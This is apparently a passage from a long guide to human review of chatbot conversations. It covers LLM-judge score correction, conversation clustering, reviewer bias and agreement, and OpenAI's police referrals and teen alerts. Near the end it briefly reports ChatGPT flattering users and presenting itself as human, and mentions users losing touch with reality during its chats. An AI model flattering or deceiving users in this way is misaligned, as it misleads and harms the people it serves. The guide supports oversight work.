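Some of the disagreement between evaluators and experts arises because human raters also disagree with each other. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between its evaluator and expert therapists who rated complete ten-turn dialogues. In the study that tested the same scale on human therapy, human raters reached a reliability of only 0.59. The two figures are different statistics, but they suggest that a team shouldn't expect an evaluator to match one expert much better than a second expert would.

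Evaluators may be better at comparing groups of sessions than at picking out individual ones. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a study of dialogues about image search, the evaluator's scores for 50 sessions correlated at 0.65 with people's scores, but both ranked the four sources of those sessions in the same order. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias towards one source, and four sources is a small test.

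What the evaluator scores also matters. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine AI agents on dialogues with three requests each. Ranking the agents by dialogue quality could give a very different order from ranking them by task success. A reading list that starts with the lowest quality scores may therefore leave sessions with good dialogue but failed tasks at the bottom.

A team that sorts flags by type should check the types as well. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models had to identify the worse of two conversations, the turn containing the flaw and the type of flaw. The weaker models labelled far too many flaws as evasion. For the weakest, evasion's share of the answers was about 42 percentage points too high. None of four rewritten prompts brought Claude Opus 4.7 up to its predecessor's level, and Tang and colleagues advise changing the model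 rather than the prompt.

### Correcting an evaluator's scores with human labels

An evaluator can score all 10,000 sessions, but the share it flags differs from the share that is bad. Suppose 10% of sessions are bad, and the evaluator catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of the good ones. It then correctly flags 7% of all sessions and wrongly flags another 9%, for a total of 16%.

When the two error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

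share bad = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the correction gives (16 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. The paper adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

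People have to measure those rates on sessions chosen without regard to the flags. If every known bad session came from the flagged pool, the catch rate would be 100% no matter how many bad sessions the flags missed.

The correction works badly when the evaluator is weak, because the denominator is then small. The flags in the stratified example catch about 17% of bad sessions and wrongly mark about 4% of good ones. With the exact rates, the formula puts the share of bad sessions at 5.75%. That estimate falls to −2% if the measured false alarm rate is one percentage point too high, and rises to 12% if it is one point too low.

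Even with the stronger evaluator, 400 randomly chosen sessions are too few to measure the error rates well. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 5 points, compared with 3 for the reviewers' own verdicts on the same sessions. The formula is more useful when a team already has plenty of labels from earlier work.

Reusing an evaluator's old error rates can give misleading results when the model being evaluated changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models mark other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the same evaluator's catch rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, reusing error rates across models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A service that replaces its chatbot's model should therefore have people label new sessions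 before it trusts the corrected scores again.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label. People label a random sample of sessions that the evaluator has also scored. In the simplest version, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the estimate is the evaluator's average over all sessions minus its average error in the sample. Suppose the evaluator flags 16% of all sessions. In a sample of 400, it flags 17.5% and people find 10.5% bad. Its average error is 7 points, so the estimated share of bad sessions is 16 − 7 = 9%.

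A refinement that Fiedler found more stable than the simple correction starts from the people's figure and gives the evaluator only part of the say:

share bad = people's rate in the sample + λ × (evaluator's rate overall − evaluator's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simplest version again, and setting it to 0 leaves out the evaluator. For this evaluator the best value is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 10.5 + 0.4 × (16 − 17.5), or 9.9%. At λ = 1, the evaluator's mistakes would make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

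How much human reading this saves depends on the evaluator. With the best λ, 400 readings are equivalent to about 520 without an evaluator. If the evaluator caught 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 2% of good ones, the same 400 readings would be equivalent to about 1,300. The human sample has to come from the same period as the sessions the evaluator scores. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the mix of sessions changes, while the simple formula remains unbiased as long as the error rates stay the same.

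Both methods usually assume that people and the evaluator label the same unit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to search results, where people judge single documents but the team wants a score for the whole query. A service has a similar mismatch if its reviewers label replies but it reports on sessions.

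### Finding patterns before anyone reads a transcript

Sampling by flag or topic requires some idea of what might go wrong. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns that nobody has thought to search for. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in several steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
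2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups from broad to narrow, and staff explore them on a map.

In a test with 19,476 artificial transcripts, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

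Clio can also show where safety classifiers make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in that group. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and people discussing Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the concern ratings also came from a model, a gap between a group's rating and its flag rate doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong, but it is a reason to read some of the sessions.

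Some misuse is visible only when sessions are compared. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Designated reviewers can then read flagged conversations.

Minimum group sizes keep rare failures out of the summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. At that minimum, a failure in 0.1% of 10,000 sessions affects only ten sessions, too few to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

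Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let three outside research groups use the tool to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Badly worded questions produced misleading categories, which were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers had first tested their questions on a public set of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

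Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives advice that applies to any tool of this kind. When the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it needs a "nothing notable" option, because otherwise it will find fault with ordinary ones. Group size is a poor measure of how common something is, because a second run on the same data produces different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group even though about 10% cover several topics. The published accuracy figures apply only to what conversations are about, not to how the chatbot behaved.

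A team that is allowed to read its own transcripts can use the groups to choose which sessions to read. With 40 groups, it could read ten random sessions from each, or 400 in total, and be sure to include small subjects that a plain random sample might miss. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team then weights each group's failure rate by the group's size, as it would for the flagged and unflagged pools.

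## Scoring a session and checking the reviewers

Reviewers who all follow the same steps produce findings that a team can count and compare. Six steps are enough for most sessions:

1. Read the session from the first message to the last. Start with what the user saw, and look at tool calls and search results if something seems wrong.
2. Record the outcome as a pass or a fail, depending on whether the user got what they came for.
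3. Mark the first turn where the session went wrong.
4. Label the kind of failure.
5. Write the reply that the chatbot should have given.
6. Rate the severity.

The first three steps follow hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025). Writing a better reply probably takes longest, but it also tests the label. If the new reply doesn't cure the fault that the reviewer has named, one of the two is wrong. For the phone customer with the unexplained roaming charge, a completed form might look like this:

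| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Fail. She has a cheaper plan, but the roaming charge is still on her bill |
| First wrong turn | Reply 3, which changed her plan without checking why the bill had gone up |
| Kind of failure | Acted on an unchecked assumption |
| Better reply | "Before I change your plan, let me check what raised this bill. I can see a roaming charge. Were you abroad last month?" |
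| Severity | Moderate. She has lost money, but the company can refund it |

The list of failure types should come from the service's own sessions. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, advise having someone who knows the subject write free-form notes, then group the notes into categories and count them. They suggest working from about 100 varied sessions and stopping when further sessions reveal no new kinds of failure. An AI assistant can search for more examples, but only after the reviewer has annotated at least 30 sessions alone.

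A few severity levels are enough. The suicide-risk rubric that Bentley and colleagues tested has three: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, and high potential for harm. One serious fault puts that aspect of the conversation in the worst level, however good the rest is. The levels describe the harm a reply could do to a user, whether or not this user was harmed.

### Why mark only the first wrong turn

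One early mistake often causes several later ones, and a list of wrong turns counts them all. Suppose 10 sessions each contain a misread date that makes seven replies wrong, and 30 sessions each contain a single wrong answer about refunds. The list has 70 entries for dates and 30 for refunds, so dates look like the bigger problem. Marking only the first wrong turn in each session gives 10 and 30, the number of sessions that fixing each problem might repair.

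*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks annotators to mark every wrong step and write a corrected action for each, which gives developers more examples per session. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about half of the failed conversations still failed whichever single reply was replaced. Reviewers should therefore also note a second mistake if it doesn't follow from the first.

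"First wrong turn" also needs a definition. In mathematics this is fairly simple, and the labellers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) eventually labelled each solution only up to its first wrong step. In a conversation, the chatbot may still correct an early mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, therefore look for the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. If one part of a system invents a fact and another part is supposed to check it, they blame the failed check.

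By similar reasoning, the phone chatbot's third reply is the one to mark, because it acted on the assumption that the customer wanted a cheaper plan. The first reply made that assumption, but the chatbot could still have looked at the bill before acting. Another reviewer might reasonably choose the first reply, and such differences are common. When experts independently labelled failed runs by AI agents for Chen and colleagues, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed slightly better, at 0.72, on which part of the system was responsible.

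Sometimes nobody can identify the turn that caused a failure, because the record may be incomplete or several mistakes may have combined. Chen and colleagues found that logs containing only the agents' outputs were not enough for at least 21% of 184 failures in an older collection. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows for combined mistakes by labelling a set of contributing steps, and settles ambiguous cases by discussion.

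An omission may not start at any one turn. For example, the chatbot never asked about the extra sedative tablets. The form therefore needs a "no single turn" entry, with room for a range of turns. The reviewer can still write the missing question for turn 3, where it would first have been natural to ask.

### Knowing how the session ended

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable to people who already know it. Outcome bias makes them judge a decision by how it turned out. A reviewer who has read the whole session may show both biases when scoring the early replies.

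van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, measured the effect among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands. The supervisors marked how a trainee had handled six fictitious cases, each of which had two possible endings. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or gets worse because of an undiagnosed clot.

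Supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when they didn't. The pass mark in Dutch education is 6, so the patients' outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored each case again, but their marks didn't change significantly.

The trainee had made the same mistake in both versions, so the lower mark may have been the fairer one, and the good ending may have hidden the fault. Reviewers of chatbot sessions may likewise blame a reasonable early reply because the session ended badly, or overlook a dangerous one because the user was lucky.

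*Investigators are human too* found that even professional investigators of patient safety incidents assigned more responsibility to staff as outcomes got worse, although they did not rate the incidents as more avoidable. More detail may not reduce this bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* suggests that a fuller record may give clinicians more material to confirm a bad outcome, and a long transcript contains plenty of such material. All these studies are about people judging other people, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people judge chatbots.

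To keep the outcome from influencing turn scores, reviewers should score each turn before seeing the later ones. The review software shows one turn, locks the reviewer's score and then shows the next. After the last turn, the reviewer learns the outcome, scores the session and marks the first wrong turn. The queue should not show that a session was selected because of a complaint or a flag, since that reveals how it ended.

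Reviewers still need facts, such as the customer's bill or the refund policy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* made a similar distinction by giving labellers the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution, to avoid steering them towards one method.

Hidden scoring also gives a fairer standard for live reviewers. The question missing from turn 3 is obvious to someone who has read all eight turns about the sedative. If most reviewers who can't see ahead accept turn 3 but object at turn 4, a team can expect a live reviewer to step in at turn 4.

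This method is slower. If it takes nine minutes a session instead of five, and a team uses it for a fifth of its sessions, each reviewer's daily total falls from 84 sessions to 72.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether reviewers apply the same standard, two of them have to score the same sessions independently. Suppose they read 200.

| | B calls it bad | B calls it fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
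| A calls it bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A calls it fine | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 sessions, or 90%. But each calls only 10% of sessions bad, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Both would call a session bad 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and fine 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

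kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This is a more realistic measure than the raw agreement of 0.90, because the two reviewers each found 20 bad sessions and had only 10 in common. With 200 sessions, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way.

Kappa depends on how common bad sessions are. If both reviewers had called 90 sessions bad and 90 fine, and disagreed on the same 20, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappa between a random sample and a pool of flagged sessions can therefore mislead. Krippendorff's alpha, which many studies report, has a similar scale and works with more than two reviewers. The 0.64 and 0.72 that Chen and colleagues report are alpha values.

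Agreement between reviewers varies widely across published studies. Ghazarian and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate how much they liked each reply in 119 written chats, and alpha was only 0.31. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate whole conversations, and alpha was 0.77, with all three giving the same rating in about three quarters of cases.

Clinicians agreed less in an earlier trial of the same safety test. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that their ratings matched in 36 to 48% of comparisons, depending on the aspect being rated. The later group had training and a form that divided the rubric into 30 specific items, which probably helped, although the conversations and the rubric were also different.

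The crowdworkers judged what they liked, while the clinicians checked for listed behaviours, so the higher figure for whole conversations doesn't mean that sessions are easier to label than replies.

### Disagreement about values

Training can't remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes aligning their standards, then scored 360 single replies on eight scales. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and hallucinations than about replies on attention disorders.

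On the scale for whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest nearly always gave a 2. In interviews, the strictest said a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

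Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, an older dataset in which raters' demographic backgrounds predicted much of their disagreement about safety. Their own study shows that even people in the same profession, using the same rubric, can disagree for reasons they can explain. It included only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common each view is.

You can tell a difference in standards from careless reading by looking at the table used to calculate kappa, but not from kappa alone. In the 200-session example, each reviewer marked 10 sessions that the other passed, so neither is stricter. If A had instead marked 20 sessions that B passed, and B none that A passed, A would clearly be applying a stricter rule, but raw agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be 0.46, almost the same as before.

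Discussion also helps show why reviewers disagree. A reviewer who overlooked a sentence usually changes the score when a colleague points it out, but one who applies a different standard has no reason to. Whoever is responsible for the chatbot then has to decide which standard to use. Until then, the team should keep both scores, because an average would hide the disagreement.

### How reviewers miss things

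Attention fades when little happens. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Scult and colleagues cite research that found the same half-hour limit as a reason not to have clinicians read every AI conversation.

Vigilance research applies more directly to people who watch live chats than to people who read transcripts, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about medical images, contrasting them with the brief signals in vigilance experiments.

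But rarity also makes readers miss things. Wolfe and others showed this in 2005 with a search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in both jobs well below 1%.

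The size of the effect may be different for reading conversations than for searching images. If it were the same, reviewers who read 1,000 sessions with 10 bad ones would miss three and report a failure rate of 0.7% instead of 1%, making the service look safer than it is.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement over one's own. It does the most damage when the machine is lenient, like the automated judge in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. That judge gave the top rating 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. It never gave the worst rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time, so a reviewer who deferred to it would have passed everything the clinicians considered actively damaging.

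A single automated score may also depend heavily on the evaluator's setup. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared 880 automated raters on the same interviews. Two raters picked at random disagreed 44% of the time about whether a person screened positive for depression. Pairs from the 75 raters that met the paper's strictest accuracy criteria still disagreed 12% of the time.

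Reviewers should therefore commit to their own score before they see the automated one. To measure how much reviewers defer to the automated score, a team can show a wrong one to half of them and none to the other half, then compare their verdicts on the same sessions.

Routine approval is harder to detect, because a reviewer can give the same tick to a good session and to one they haven't read. Reading times give some indication. A 1,200-word session takes about five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it in 40 seconds can't have read it all. The cause may be workload rather than carelessness. In the AMIE study, for example, doctors had no chance to read the transcript or summary before 16 of 60 visits.

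### Checking the reviewers

The most promising check on reviewers is to add sessions with known failures to their queue. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. The researchers either mixed in extra displays that always contained a T or added a batch in which half did, and gave feedback on these extra displays. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the real displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

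A follow-up experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the added displays. Known cases that all contain explicit threats of suicide may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a slowly increasing dose. A team's known cases should include subtle failures and failures that build up over many turns.

Known cases can also make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at recognising real problems. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared known cases with double reading in a simulated search for tumours. With known cases, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they did not become convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The trade-off may be better for finished chats, since a false alarm usually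 means only that a second person has to read the session.

If a reviewer reads 84 sessions a day and 1% are bad, including about eight known bad sessions among them would raise the share to 10%. The known sessions can also be used to estimate the reviewer's catch rate, though slowly. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has an observed catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92%.

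Shuffling flagged and unflagged sessions into one queue is an easier way to make failures less rare. In the earlier example of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged readings, 12.5% of the combined queue was bad, compared with 5% of the unflagged sessions. Shuffling also keeps reviewers from knowing which sessions the evaluator flagged.

Double reading helps less than it would if reviewers' misses were independent. In that case, two reviewers who each miss 30% of bad sessions would both miss only 9%. But Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Double reading also doubles the reviewers' work, so it makes most sense for the most serious topics and for a small random sample, which a team needs anyway to calculate kappa.

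Rotating reviewers keeps a pair from developing a standard of their own. Bentley and colleagues rotated the clinicians assigned to each conversation and did not tell them which chatbot they were rating. After every 30 conversations, the researchers checked agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback. The researchers did not test whether rotation itself improved the ratings.

Time limits should depend on the job. Mackworth's results support short shifts for people who watch live chats. There is less support for making people read more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

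### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Checks like these depend on reviewers still caring about the work after several weeks. The eight statistics tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues reviewed an AI assistant's chats for three months alongside their teaching. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. At five conversations a week each, the tutors together would have read about 480 in twelve weeks. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

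By the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors were calling the work "boring" and "tiring", and they mentioned it less and less in their meetings. The number of conversations was manageable, but they disliked the repetition and not knowing whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Seven of the eight tutors valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
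| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on each tutor's feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to get advice on hard cases |
| Messages to a student's inbox | Let tutors address specific errors, but students couldn't reply |
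| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw some effect and wanted it to be continuous |

The questionnaire results were less favourable than those from the workshops. Seven tutors felt more competent after the changes and one felt the same. But all except one rated their connection with other people the same as or lower than before, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that sharing made the tutors notice what the work had lacked. Tutors used the new screens for only about three weeks, near the end of term, and there was no comparison group. The study measured the tutors' experience of the work, so it can't show whether they caught more errors.

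The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One noticed that he had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, partly out of fairness. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they differ, but that the teaching team or the company behind the assistant has to decide how the assistant should behave.

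Tutors used the popular filter to find the most interesting conversations. Those are not a random sample, which is a problem for measuring failure rates. A service could let reviewers choose half of their sessions and assign the other half at random, using only the random half to estimate how often the chatbot fails.

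## Acting on a dangerous conversation, and the limits on reading it

A reviewer who reads a session after it ends can't change the replies but may still be able to help someone. If a user writes on Friday evening that he will attack a colleague on Monday, a reviewer who reads the transcript on Saturday has about two days to respond. The time left depends on how quickly a flag reaches a person who can act. That person also has to read private conversations, most of which turn out to be harmless.

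### The steps and the delay each adds

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence by ChatGPT users. OpenAI gives no times for any step, so the delays in the table are assumptions for one case.

| Step | What happens | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools pick out an account or conversation | 1 minute |
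| Queue | The flag waits for a reviewer | 6 hours |
| Reading in context | Trained staff read the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of earlier behaviour | 15 minutes |
| Investigation | Staff assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts for the hard ones | 3 hours |
| Police | Staff notify the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others | 2 hours to find and brief the right force |

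The police learn of this case a little over 11 hours after the user wrote the message. A reviewer who read twice as fast would save less than eight minutes, but halving the queue would save three hours. A service that wants to act sooner should therefore measure waiting time before it asks reviewers to read faster.

OpenAI can act on an account as soon as someone has read the conversation. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. A ban removes the user's access, but it doesn't warn the colleague, and the company can no longer see what the user is planning. Lesser measures don't require a reviewer. In a 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI describes a system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically.

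In October 2026 OpenAI announced a faster measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. This avoids the wait for human review, but it may also interrupt a novelist writing a violent chapter, and a user who really is dangerous can continue somewhere else.

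The process is different for suicidal users. In 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to be notified. These notices can go out right after the reading step, about six hours after the message in the example. But an adult who hasn't named a contact depends on the chatbot's advice to seek help.

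People can also report a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that the company responds to user reports and outside notices as well as automated flags. Allan Brooks discovered that asking the chatbot to report the conversation doesn't work.

### OpenAI's referrals to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

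Without such details, the figure could mean that OpenAI refers too many people or too few. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, or about 4.5 million for every referral. If one user in a million were seriously planning violence that quarter, there would be about 900 such people, and 200 referrals would reach at most 22% of them. If there were only 50 such people, at least three quarters of the referrals would be false alarms.

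OpenAI also said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, and linked to two news reports. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

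Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around 20 June. The referral therefore seems to have come before the quarter that the figure covers, so it is an example of what a referral can do but not one of the 200.

His lawyer also objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell whether he or the chatbot had raised each idea. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, for the same reason that a reviewer needs both.

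OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but as Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to particular measures. The most useful would be the number of flags, the share that a person read, the time from flag to reading, and the number of referrals that police found credible. The report should also count missed threats, meaning violent incidents involving users whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

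### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

One such miss is public. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for content about violence. It had considered telling the police but decided the account did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious harm. It later found the attacker had opened a second account.

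Families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI has disputed the allegations in other families' lawsuits over harm to their children.

In this case, the flag worked and the conversations reached human reviewers. The decision that followed was wrong, or at least looks wrong now. Anyone judging it today knows how terrible the outcome was, which makes outcome bias hard to avoid. A fairer test would give experienced reviewers the June 2025 conversations, mixed with those of other banned users who never hurt anyone, and ask which ones they would refer.

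The rule for live intervention is to act when the chance of harm is greater than C / H. Suppose an unneeded police visit (C) counts as 20 units of harm, a mass shooting (H) counts as 100,000, and one in 1,000 banned users would go on to commit a mass shooting. If a visit always prevented the attack, the threshold would be 0.02%, and OpenAI should refer all 1,000 users. If a visit eight months ahead prevented only one attack in ten, H would fall to 10,000 and the threshold would rise to 0.2%. OpenAI should then refer only users who seem at least twice as likely to attack as the average banned user.

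A referral policy depends partly on what the police can do with an early warning, which a company can learn only by asking them. OpenAI's criteria, as it described them in April 2026, are flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, method or time. But the risk still has to be imminent, which is hard to establish for someone months away from acting.

### Alerts about teenagers

OpenAI gives users a teen version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents who link their account to their child's may get an email, text message or push notification when the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. They don't see the conversation, and OpenAI tells them only what they need to keep the child safe. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it deactivates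 a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

Tests in autumn 2026 found serious gaps in ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, gave the product that rating after it failed in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, describes guardrails that did not work as promised. Safeguards meant to alert parents to suicide risk failed to do so, according to Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

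An alert may be missing because the classifier did not flag the conversation, a reviewer dismissed it or had not yet opened it, or the message was not delivered. Each cause needs a different fix, but an outside tester can see only that no alert came. OpenAI could trace each test conversation through its own logs and publish the step where it stopped.

Even perfect alerts reach only linked families. Suppose 1,000 teenagers are in acute distress, 40% have a linked parent, the system flags 80% of those, and reviewers confirm 90% of the flags. Alerts would then reach the parents of 288 of the 1,000 teenagers.

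| Stage | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|
| In acute distress | 1,000 |
| Linked to a parent | 400 |
| Flagged | 320 |
| Confirmed, and the parent notified | 288 |

The final figure would rise to 360 if the classifier missed nobody, or to 432 if the classifier stayed the same but 60% of the teenagers had linked accounts. A company that wants to reach more parents might therefore gain more from making accounts easier to link than from improving the classifier.

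Sending more alerts can also do harm. A parent who is the cause of the distress may react badly, and a teenager who gets into trouble over a false alarm may not confide in anyone the next time. A test that counts only missing alerts doesn't measure false alarms, so testers should also run conversations that shouldn't trigger an alert, such as those about sad novels and bad days at school.

### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

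The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A former member, called Sarah in the article, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

A small team can easily fall behind. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the 900 people in 900 million who are planning violence in a given quarter, along with 0.01% of everyone else. That produces 810 correct flags and about 90,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. Reading them all at ten minutes each takes about 15,000 hours a quarter, the work of 33 full-time reviewers. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of users, which would still be very accurate, the service needs about 330 reviewers.

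With too few reviewers, the delay keeps growing. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and the team can read 800, the backlog after 30 days is 6,000 flags. If the team reads them in order, a flag that arrives then will wait seven and a half days. Reading the most serious flags first means the clearest cases are reviewed sooner, but the subtle ones may never be read. The team can at least read a small random sample of the unread flags to learn what it is missing.

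Teams can also miss problems they aren't looking for. When users began losing touch with reality during conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### Project Lily and what redaction misses

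People also read conversations that nobody has flagged. Cox reports, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors often see whole conversations. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT flatter users less and stop it from presenting itself as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

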